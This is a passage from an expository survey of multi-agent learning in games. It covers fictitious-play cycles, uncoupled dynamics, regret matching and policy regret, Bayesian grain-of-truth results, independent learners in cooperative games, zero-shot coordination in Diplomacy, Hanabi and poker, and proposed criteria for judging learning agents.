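| 15–26 | Blue | Blue | Imitator |
| 27–45 | Blue | Red | Trendsetter |
| 46–74 | Red | Red | Imitator |
| 75–118 | Red | Green | Trendsetter |
| 119–184 | Green | Green | Imitator |

The cycle continues for ever, and each phase lasts about one and a half times as long as the one before, because a longer record takes more days to outweigh. As a result, even the long-run frequencies keep moving. Two thirds of the trendsetter's days have been red by day 74, and nearly two thirds have been green by day 184. Each player assumes that the other's habits are fixed but keeps giving the other a reason to change them.

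The failure depends partly on the starting point. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started the players with random mixed strategies instead of single actions, and they reached equilibrium about a third of the time in a game of this type. People do somewhat better than the theory predicts. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly played such games. Their choices cycled strongly, but their average play stayed close to equilibrium.

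Frequencies can also converge while the players do badly. Suppose two drivers begin on different sides of the road. Each then chooses the side the other has used more often, or his original side if the other has used both equally. They swap sides on the second day, swap back on the third, and repeat the cycle. Each uses both sides equally often, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but they never choose the same side. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give coordination games in which rules of this type don't converge at all. They also find that players who eventually forget the past and make occasional random changes do learn to coordinate.

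### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

Fictitious play and independent Q-learning don't use the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. Under an uncoupled rule, a player can adjust her strategy based on her own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the others' payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with just one equilibrium. This result follows from the players not knowing each other's payoffs, and it doesn't require them to be rational.

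One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each of whom chooses between two actions. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal probability. The proof then goes as follows:

1. As in the game between the government and the pauper, a player's equilibrium probability depends on someone else's payoffs. A slight change in the third player's payoffs moves the first player's equilibrium probability from 0.5 to, say, 0.51, and leaves the other two at 0.5.
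2. If the rule always finds the equilibrium, then in the changed game the first player must stay at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5.
3. The first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, and so are the current strategies. An uncoupled rule must therefore keep him at 0.51 in the original game too, where he should be moving back to 0.5.

The same is true of the other two players, so no player corrects their own errors. An equilibrium is stable only if small errors die out in every direction. This requires the rates at which each player's error grows on its own to sum to a negative number. Here they sum to zero, so some small errors must persist or grow.

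The theorem doesn't apply to zero-sum games, because a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell also contrast their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know each other's strategies are in equilibrium. Players who follow an uncoupled rule can use the same knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee they will reach equilibrium.

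Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can always find an equilibrium in which no one randomises, if the game has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that a simple rule also finds one in nearly all games that have such an equilibrium and enough players.

*The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, by Young, describes a rule for reaching mixed equilibria called regret testing. A player picks a mixed strategy at random and uses it for many rounds. If some single action would have done noticeably better over those rounds, she picks a new strategy at random, and otherwise she keeps the old one. If both players in a two-player game do this with suitable settings, they are close to equilibrium in almost all rounds. Young says that such players reach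 equilibrium "more or less by accident", and the search can take a very long time. If it were always quick, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating it, and there is strong evidence that no quick method exists.

### Rules that may use everything

A designer who knows all the payoffs could build them into the learning rule. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some games, even then, no continuous rule leads the players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The theorem covers rules in which the players' current mixed strategies fully determine the next ones, so it does not apply to rules that use randomness or memory of earlier play.

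The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy profiles has no hole in it, so some starting points never lead to an equilibrium. Similarly, if a continuous rule keeps every point on the rim of a disc in place and draws in the points near the rim, some point inside the disc never flows to the rim.

This game is exceptional because a small change in its payoffs breaks up the loop. Milionis and colleagues also give a version for approximate equilibria that covers a range of games around it, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Both versions use a demanding definition of convergence that applies to the whole set of exact or approximate equilibria, so a rule that reached some of them but moved away from the rest would fail.

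*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) returns to the question with a less demanding definition. One rule converges in every game, which is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. This is useless as a method of learning because the players must find the equilibrium before taking the first step. The paper conjectures that this difficulty is general, in the sense that if some rule always led to equilibrium and each of its steps were easy to compute, every problem in PPAD would have a fast solution. It proves this for particular kinds of rules. The general conjecture is harder to prove because a rule with easy steps might still need an enormous number of them, so its existence wouldn't directly contradict the known hardness results.

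### Learning without regret

A player may do better to aim for low regret, which she can achieve whatever the others do. Regret is how much more she would have earned by always playing the one action that turned out best, given what the others actually did. The two drivers who always miss each other have high regret, because either could have matched the other driver half the time by staying on one side.

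Young describes a simple rule called regret matching, developed by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. For each action b, the player keeps a running total S(b) of how much more she would have earned so far by always playing b. She then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If none is positive, she chooses at random.

This rule brings her average regret per round toward zero whatever her opponents do, as long as they can't see her random choice before they act. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let S⁺(b) be S(b) if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In each round, S(b) changes by the payoff of b minus the payoff she receives. Because she plays each action in proportion to S⁺(b), the expected changes weighted by S⁺(b) add up to zero. On average, the sum of the squares of S⁺(b) can then grow only through the squares of the changes,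 which are at most 1 for each action. With n actions, the expected sum after T rounds is at most nT, so the largest total is at most √(nT) on average. Her average regret per round is therefore at most √(n/T), which is about 0.014 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

If all the players keep their regret low, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. To see this, let φ(a) be the fraction of rounds in which the players chose the joint action a. Player i's regret per round for not having always played b is

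Σ φ(a) × [ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ], summed over all joint actions a.

This is also what player i would gain by playing b instead of following a referee who draws joint actions from φ. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by doing so. If every player's regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε, so φ is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε.

In a two-player zero-sum game, players who both have low regret also earn close to the value of the game on average. This is because each player's best fixed action against any record of play earns at least that player's value.

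This result is weaker than reaching a Nash equilibrium. The imitator and the trendsetter have almost no regret. By day 184 the imitator has 112 points and could have had 116 by always wearing green, while the trendsetter has 72 and could have had 77 by always wearing blue. Their average play is therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, though each keeps changing colour. Together they score one point every day, compared with two thirds of a point in the Nash equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues note that in zero-sum games, day-to-day play under rules of this kind can be periodic or even chaotic, while the averages converge as expected.

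### When the opponent would have acted differently

Regret compares what a player earned with what another action would have earned against the same moves by the others. But if she had acted differently, they might have too. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give a game in which this matters:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
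| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is dominant for the row player. But if she plays it repeatedly, an attentive column player will learn to play left, and she will get 2 per round. If she keeps playing up instead, he will learn to play right, and she will get 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that "one cannot separate learning from teaching".

Ordinary regret is higher for the better of these two strategies. If the row player always plays up, her opponent mostly plays right. Down would have earned her 4 against right, so her regret is 1 per round. If she always plays down, her opponent mostly plays left, against which up would have earned only 1, so she has no regret. A rule that guarantees low regret will therefore lead her away from up and towards the lower payoff.

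In 2012 the computer scientists Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a different measure, policy regret. It compares what a player earned with what she would have earned by playing one action from the start, including the changes this would have made to the others' behaviour. If R(b₁, …, bₜ₋₁) stands for the opponent's move in round t after the player's earlier moves, the two measures for T rounds are:

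- regret: max over b of Σ u(b, R(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)) − Σ u(aₜ, R(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁));
- policy regret: max over b of Σ u(b, R(b, …, b)) − Σ u(aₜ, R(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)).

Once the column player has adapted, the measures per round are as follows:

| Row player's strategy | Column player's reply | Payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | Right | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always down | Left | 2 | 0 | 1 |

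For a lone decision maker whose actions don't affect later conditions, the two measures are the same. In a game, policy regret is closer to what a player cares about, but she can't calculate it from the record, which doesn't show how the others would have responded if she had played differently.

Arora and his colleagues also proved that no learning rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose an opponent secretly chooses a move, and will always be generous if the player's first move matches it and always hostile if it doesn't. She has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers her payoff in every later round. She can do better against an opponent who remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, because she can try each action for a long stretch, let his behaviour settle, and compare the results.

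### Bayesian learning

A player could avoid this problem by considering the opponent's whole strategy, including how it responds to her. She assigns a probability to each strategy he might be using in the repeated game, updates these probabilities as he plays, and always chooses a best response to them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the players learn this way and none of them gives zero probability to anything that can actually happen, they will eventually predict each other accurately, and their play will approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

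Suppose the two strangers on the game show play every day, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each believes that the other will give until some day, or until anyone takes, and then take for ever. Each puts a 20% probability on the other being a player who gives for ever, and 80% on the other being a player who has a 10% chance of starting to take on each day. Giving for another day is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other is about to start taking is below about two thirds, so both give every day. After 50 days, each is 98% sure that the other will never start taking.

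Each player's best response here is to give for ever, which is one of the strategies the other considered possible. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. Even if the 20% were one in a million, the players would reach the same confidence after about 170 days. If it were zero, though, each would keep expecting a 10% chance of betrayal every day, however long they cooperated.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar set of strategies as a basic example. The example works because a best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the other players use is itself in the set. A player who considers only a few strategies may well meet someone who uses another, so the set should be large, but large sets with this property are difficult to find.

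John Nachbar showed in 1997 how hard this is. Suppose a player in repeated matching pennies wants to match, doesn't randomise, and can learn to predict every strategy in some set. Suppose also that the set is varied enough that swapping heads and tails in any of its strategies gives another strategy in the set. If the set contains her own strategy, it also contains the strategy of always showing the opposite of what she shows. An opponent who uses that strategy will beat her in every round, so she never learns to predict it, which contradicts the first assumption. The set must therefore be less varied, leave out her own strategy, or contain strategies she can't learn to predict.

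Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young added in 2001 that learning can be impossible when players don't know each other's payoffs. As Young explains the result, the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game starts, and each player sees only her own. If the players are perfectly rational, there is a positive probability that at least one of them never learns to predict the other and that their play never approaches equilibrium, and this is certain if the range is narrow enough.

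The reason is easiest to see in a game like matching pennies if the players care only about the current round and base their forecasts only on past play. A perfectly rational player randomises only if her forecast makes her exactly indifferent between the two sides, and because her payoffs are randomly drawn, there is no chance of that. Each player therefore always has a single best action. If both could predict each other well, each would know which side the other was about to show, and the player about to lose would switch, making the other's prediction wrong.

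Young points out that this theorem can fail if each player knows a finite list of possible payoffs that includes the other's actual ones, or if the players only nearly maximise. He considers the second a mild concession, since people don't optimise exactly anyway. In one rule that relies on near-maximising, each player adopts a random hypothesis about the other's mixed strategy, plays close to a best response, and adopts a new hypothesis whenever the evidence contradicts the old one. With suitable settings, players who follow this rule are close to equilibrium nearly all the time.

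### A large set with a grain of truth

The search for a large set of strategies made little progress until *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) described one that contains every strategy a computer program can follow. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, corrected and completed the solution in 2025. Their set also contains the best responses of players who hold beliefs about the strategies in it.

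The obstacle is the loop that Holmes and Moriarty faced. If each player's program predicts the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. Wyeth and colleagues instead give the programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program's probability of producing a certain output is above or below a given value. The program being asked about may itself use the oracle. If the probability equals that value, the oracle may answer at random.

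This freedom removes the contradiction in Nachbar's argument. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to show heads or tails, and then shows the less likely one. Any definite reply would be wrong. But if the oracle replies at random with equal odds, the program shows each side half the time, and the reply is consistent. Players in matching pennies can therefore end up randomising as the equilibrium requires, without being told to.

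Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs about this set approach a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game. If the players don't know the game either, a Bayesian may stop exploring too early and get stuck with a poor strategy. In that case, players can use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and draws again. In the long run, each player's strategy is then almost certain to be close to a best response.

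No one can build such an oracle exactly. A program can approximate one as closely as desired, but it can't compute how close the approximation is. The result therefore shows that learning from consistent beliefs about a very large set of strategies is possible in principle, but it leaves open how real players could do it. It is compatible with Foster and Young's theorem because that theorem needs payoffs from a continuous range, while the set of programs is countable.

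### When the learners share a payoff

Learners that ignore the fact that the others are learning too often do well if they all have the same payoff. In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained teams of software agents on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit and learned independently, using a neural network instead of a table. These teams did as well as or better than teams trained with leading methods that learn about joint actions. The learning method, PPO, limits how much an agent's policy can change in one update, which may help because each agent's environment then changes only gradually. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) still used independent PPO as its main baseline.

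Theory gives a partial explanation. If one agent changes its policy and gains, the shared payoff rises for everyone. Agents that change one at a time therefore can't go round in circles like the imitator and the trendsetter. But they may stop too early, as in the climbing game of Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, where both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
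| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While both agents are still choosing at random, C has the highest average payoff for each, so they settle on C and get 5. The row agent then finds that B earns 6, and the column agent finds that B now earns 7. They stop there because an agent that tried A alone would get −30, and they can get 11 only if both switch to A at once.

Several methods come with guarantees for such problems. In *Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015), learners ignore one another and keep their policies fixed for long periods, so each faces a true Markov decision process while collecting evidence. They converge to an equilibrium in games where some sequence of single-player improvements always leads to one. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, go further with a method that finds the best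 joint policy for a team. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence to approximate equilibrium for learners that respond only to their own payoffs. The proof covers games where the players' interests are opposed or identical, but not the general-sum games in between.

Learning about joint actions doesn't always help a team coordinate. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained pairs of predators to hunt pairs of prey on a grid. In some pairs, each predator had its own Q-table, while in others the two shared a table of their 25 joint actions and each chose its move by averaging over what its partner might do. The sharing pairs coordinated no more than the others and performed worse. When both predators instead acted on the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey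 42% sooner on a small grid, if neither predators nor prey tired. They gained nothing on a larger grid, where they had mostly never tried the best joint action. The prey were also learning and one predator could make a capture alone, so this isn't a pure test of shared payoffs.

The advantage of independent learning also depends on the task. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares 16 learning methods in games where the agents' interests partly conflict. Some methods give each agent information about all the others during training, but not afterwards. These methods did better than independent learners in tasks that rewarded coordination or required the agents to control free-riding, but independent learners matched or beat them in tasks that rewarded sustained reciprocity. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), independent learning works in simple cooperative tasks but struggles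 in competitive tasks and in more complex cooperative ones.

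## If no strategy is best against everyone, what should an agent be built and judged to do?

Agents that train together may coordinate well with each other but badly with anyone else, so a high score means little without knowing who the other players were. Programs for Diplomacy, Hanabi and poker show how much an agent's results can depend on the other players.

### The same program in different company

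In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe by moving their armies and fleets at the same time. They need allies because one player's units can support another's attack, but the supporting order has to match the attack exactly. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so an ally has to guess which attack to support.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, meaning that it learned from games against copies of itself. In a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. For the full game, they put one agent among six copies of another. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. DipNet and SearchBot are older agents that learned from human games, and the fourth agent started from human games and then improved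 by self-play:

| The lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six of the fourth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Fourth agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots gets less than an equal share, but one SearchBot among six DORAs gets almost nothing. Even DORA agents from two separate training runs played badly together. An agent from one run scored 7.5% among six copies of the agent from the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse matchup. Bakhtin and colleagues think that each run settles on a different equilibrium, so a newcomer fails to coordinate with the other players, like the husband who goes to *Wondrous Love* while his wife is at *Lethal Weapon*.

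They also froze DORA in the two-player version and trained a new agent only to beat it. With DORA as a fixed environment, the new agent won 90.5% of the time. A minimax strategy would have kept any opponent to at most 50% on average over the two sides, so DORA's strategy was far from minimax, even though it beat top human players.

In Hanabi, the players share a single score of up to 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited number of hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same self-play method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Each averaged 23.97 with the partner it had trained with, but pairs from different runs averaged 2.52. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

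Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each gets 1, or 0.9 if it is the tenth lever. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the first nine, but agents from two separate runs choose the same one only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. The rules don't distinguish those nine levers from each other, but the tenth has a unique payoff, so two strangers can both choose it and get 0.9.

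Their remedy, other-play, trains an agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable parts of the game have been shuffled. If J is the shared expected payoff and φ is a random relabelling, it looks for the pair of policies that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In Hanabi, the interchangeable parts are the five colours. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task about which cards are playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Scores with the original partners stayed at about 24. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

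The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner's designer has reasoned the same way. A partner trained by self-play never chooses it, so anyone paired with such a partner should guess among the other nine levers. Zero-shot coordination, the problem that other-play addresses, assumes that the partner's designer was also preparing for unfamiliar partners. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) contrasts this with ad hoc team play, where an agent has to do well with any partner that plays well in its own team. That requirement is unrealistic in Hanabi, because teams can play well with very different conventions.

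Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, also learned by self-play, but it played well against people it hadn't trained with. Over 10,000 six-player hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) No theorem guaranteed this result, because self-play of this kind is sure to approach equilibrium only in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy could lose if the opponents don't play their own equilibrium strategies. Pluribus lost little by not knowing its opponents' habits, probably because poker forbids collusion, whereas Diplomacy players need allies.

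Revan MacQueen and James Wright made this idea more precise in 2023 by proving that self-play produces strategies with limited vulnerability to unfamiliar opponents if the game is close to a sum of two-player zero-sum games and its equilibria are close to equilibria of those smaller games. They tested the idea on a small version of poker.

### Unfamiliar partners now

Researchers made progress in Diplomacy by keeping agents close to human play. The method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) rewards an agent for its results but penalises it for departing from a model of how people play. The agent therefore tends to find strategies that work in the equilibrium people already play. Two agents trained this way ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players.

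For cooperative games, the largest recent advance came from general-purpose language models. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave coding agents the rules of a game and asked them to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. The coding agents could test their programs only against copies, as in self-play. Here are some of the scores in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, and Yokai, a memory game with cards:

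| Method | Overcooked V2, own partner | Overcooked V2, partner from another run | Yokai, own partner | Yokai, partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The Overcooked scores are for one of six kitchen layouts, and the Yokai scores are for nine cards and perfect memory. The coding agents lost almost nothing when they changed partners. But in one layout where partners have to form a convention during play, the score of GPT-6 Astra's programs fell from 214 to 177 with partners from other runs. That was still far above the best older method's 23. Memory of the benchmark is unlikely to explain the high scores, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six layouts.

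The partners in the table came from the same model, so the test was easier than playing with a true stranger, but Chirra and colleagues report that programs from different model families were also compatible. In Hanabi, they also gave the coding agents a written set of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs worked better with a bot that follows these conventions than earlier methods did. Written conventions solve the lever problem directly because they give the levers names that both partners know.

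Two other studies from 2026 found more uneven results. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi and o4-mini 11.3 when each played with copies of itself, and mixed teams scored between the two. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, one model's coordination score in a hard survival game was 0.7% when it had the basic rules and rose to 8.8% when it also received rules about coordinating and cues during play.

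*NestRL* (2026) compares a language-model agent with one trained specifically with partners who adapt. The language-model agent always succeeded with partners who didn't adapt. With adaptive partners, it did better than the specially trained agent when partner and agent had the same abilities (89% success versus 82%), but worse when their abilities differed (33% versus 77%).

### Five research agendas

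These results raise the question of what designers should aim for. Shoham and colleagues argued in 2006 that research on learning in games lacked a clear answer because it mixed five different agendas:

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success | Who the others are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | How can learning rules compute properties of a game, such as an equilibrium? | A correct answer at a reasonable cost | Parts of the calculation |
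| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn? | A model that matches their behaviour | Whoever the researcher is studying |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | No player gains by switching to another rule | Players who use the other rules in the equilibrium |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should several controllers run one system? | A high joint payoff with little computing and communication | Controllers that share a payoff and follow the designer's instructions |
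| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent earn a high payoff? | A high payoff against a realistic class of opponents | Independent players from that class |

A method can succeed on one agenda and fail on another. The Hanabi agents that averaged 23.97 with their own partners are a success if one designer controls the whole team, but useless to someone who needs an agent that can play with strangers. Shoham and colleagues complain that many papers prove that copies of some learning rule reach an equilibrium but don't explain why anyone should want this. They say that convergence is not a goal in itself on the last agenda.

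Young replied that "high payoff" is usually not well defined in a game, because players can only optimise given what the others do. One could instead require a player's average payoff to approach what she would get in some equilibrium. But in a repeated game with patient players, almost any combination of payoffs above the players' security levels is an equilibrium payoff, so this standard excludes very little. Requiring the players' behaviour to approach an equilibrium is much more demanding. One could also accept another set of outcomes that has its own justification, such as the coarse correlated equilibria that players with low regret approach.

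Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, found the agendas useful but doubted that research divides neatly among them. They thought the two prescriptive agendas merge, because most agents cooperate with some players and compete with others. For example, parents who each want to save their own time may end up sharing the drive to school. They have no common payoff, but from a distance the arrangement looks like a well-run transport system.

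*Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning* (Gordon, 2006) added two agendas that come before any learning, modelling and design. Modelling means deciding which parts of a problem to treat as a game. For instance, robots playing Capture the Flag could reason about every turn of a motor, or only about choices such as "patrol" and "chase". Design means changing the situation, for example when the robots' owner gives them a way to send messages.

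Gordon also showed that low regret and equilibrium in a repeated game don't guarantee high payoffs. In his version of the film game, a couple choose between football and opera every weekend. Each gets 4 for seeing their own favourite together, 3 for seeing the other's favourite together, and 0 for going alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, a player who gets only the security level earns about 170 in total, while taking turns would earn each of them about 350. Low regret and equilibrium are both compatible with payoffs near 170. Gordon therefore wants learning rules that reach an equilibrium on the Pareto frontier, where no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. Several rules do this when they play copies of themselves, but mostly because all the copies make the same offer and wait for the others to accept it.

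### Testing two sets of criteria

To turn the last agenda into something that a designer can check, one has to say which opponents matter and how well the agent should do against each. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for repeated games with two players. For any small ε, the agent's average payoff should be at least:

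- against any opponent from a stated class, the payoff of a best response to that opponent, less ε;
- against any other opponent, the agent's security level, less ε;
- against a copy of itself, the lowest payoff it would get in any equilibrium on the Pareto frontier, less ε.

The agent must meet these requirements with high probability within a reasonable number of rounds. The designer chooses the class of opponents. Powers and Shoham begin with stationary opponents, whose action probabilities stay the same in every round.

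Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *AWESOME*, set two requirements that they consider the minimum. A learning rule should eventually play a best response to stationary opponents, and copies of it should converge to a Nash equilibrium of the single round. Their rule, also called AWESOME, was the first to achieve both in games with any number of players and actions while observing only the others' actions. It works in three steps:

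1. Before play, it computes an equilibrium of the game and starts by playing its part.
2. After each block of rounds, it compares how often everyone chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If the difference is too large, it drops the equilibrium and looks for a best response to what the others seem to be doing.
3. If the others' frequencies then change too much from one block to the next, it forgets everything and starts again.

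The blocks get longer and the permitted differences get smaller, so that chance alone becomes less and less likely to trigger a restart. AWESOME requires known payoffs, and all copies have to compute the same equilibrium at the start.

Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken shows how the two sets of criteria differ:

| | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Yield | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

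Always yielding guarantees a player 1, which is the security level. The game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields, and a third in which both dare two thirds of the time and earn 4/3 on average. Players who took turns daring would average 2.5. If the stated class is stationary opponents, the criteria give the following:

| Opponent | Best possible average | Powers and Shoham require | AWESOME guarantees in the long run |
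|---|---|---|---|
| Dares half the time | 2 | About 2 | 2 |
| Always dares | 1 | About 1 | 1 |
| Copies the player's last move | 2.5 | About 1 or more | Nothing |
| A copy of the agent | 2.5 each, if they share equally | About 1 or more | 4 and 1, or 4/3 each |

The copying opponent is outside the stated class of opponents because its choices depend on past moves. Against it, a player does best to alternate between daring and yielding, always choosing the opposite of what the opponent is about to do. An agent that meets either set of criteria might never discover this. A designer who expects such opponents should add them to the class, but the agent then has more possibilities to tell apart.

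Powers and Shoham's requirement for self-play is also weak in this game. All three equilibria are on the Pareto frontier, so an agent can meet the requirement and still end up in its worst equilibrium, with a payoff of 1. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) replaces it with a stronger requirement that the copies' average payoffs be Pareto optimal among everything they could achieve over many rounds. Always yielding fails this test because both players would do better by taking turns.

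AWESOME's guarantee excludes turn-taking, because it requires the copies to settle on fixed probabilities for each round. Powers and Shoham find this requirement hard to justify. Conitzer and Sandholm reply that equilibria of the single round are simple, always exist, and remain equilibria however much the players value future payoffs. They also defend paying attention to stationary opponents, who may be simple hand-written programs, defective machines, or people content with what they already earn.

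No criterion can require an agent to get the best possible result against every opponent. Powers and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma like the one on the game show. One opponent gives until the player first takes, and always takes after that. Another gives until the player first gives, and always takes after that. The player can't know which one she has met, and her first move ruins her prospects with one of them. Powers and colleagues therefore judge an agent only after an initial period of exploration, by what it could still achieve from then on.

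The security requirement also has a drawback. In Chicken, an agent that always secures at least 1 must yield to an opponent who never stops daring. Anyone who knows this can dare every time and earn 4. Two agents that both meet the requirement therefore can't be in equilibrium with each other, because each would do better to abandon the requirement and dare every time. This means an agent can succeed on the last of the five agendas but fail on the normative one.

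### Ranking depends on who is present

Powers and Shoham tested an algorithm that meets their criteria for stationary opponents. It starts by bullying, which means committing to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff when the opponent best-responds. In Chicken, that means daring every time. If the opponent seems stationary, the algorithm switches to a best response. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that is working and responds to recent play if it isn't. It falls back on a maximin strategy whenever its average payoff drops below the security level.

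The algorithm competed in a tournament with ten other strategies, over a large collection of games. It earned more than any other entrant against every opponent except itself. A pure bully earned more against the algorithm than the algorithm did against itself, because the algorithm gives way to bullies. But bullies did badly against each other, so the value of bullying depended on how many other entrants did it.

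Rock-paper-scissors shows this more simply. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and most entrants always make the same choice. Each entrant's average score against the whole field is:

| Entrant | 10 rock, 10 paper, 10 scissors | 20 rock, 10 paper, 10 scissors | 10 rock, 10 paper, 20 scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
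| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the entrant that always plays paper comes first in one field and last in another, even though no entrant changes how it plays. The entrant that chooses at random is using the equilibrium strategy and breaks even on average against everyone, which is rarely enough to win a tournament. Shoham and colleagues describe a 2005 championship in Toronto with 495 people. In a knockout of that size, a player who wins each match with probability 1/2 has about one chance in 500 of winning the event. The winner in Toronto said he tried to read his opponents' minds.

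The mix of strategies an agent faces may change as people copy whatever is working. In the model that Tuyls and Parsons use, a strategy's share x of the population grows at the rate x(u − ū), where u is the strategy's payoff and ū is the population's average payoff. They describe a study of ten traders in two kinds of auction, where each trader used an automated bidding strategy, a strategy that imitates people, or honest bidding. From an even split between the first two, the automated strategy took over in an auction that matched buyers and sellers at set times, while the strategy that imitates people took over in one where trades could happen at any moment. Other starting mixtures can lead to other results, so one way to compare strategies is to count the starting mixtures that lead to each.

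A rating method can also correct for an unbalanced field. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one in 2018, called Nash averaging. Imagine two people who each pick an entrant and receive a payoff according to how well their entrant does against the other. This is a two-player zero-sum game. Nash averaging finds its equilibrium, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several, and rates entrant i by its average result against that mixture:

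rating of i = Σ p(j) × A(i, j), summed over all entrants j.

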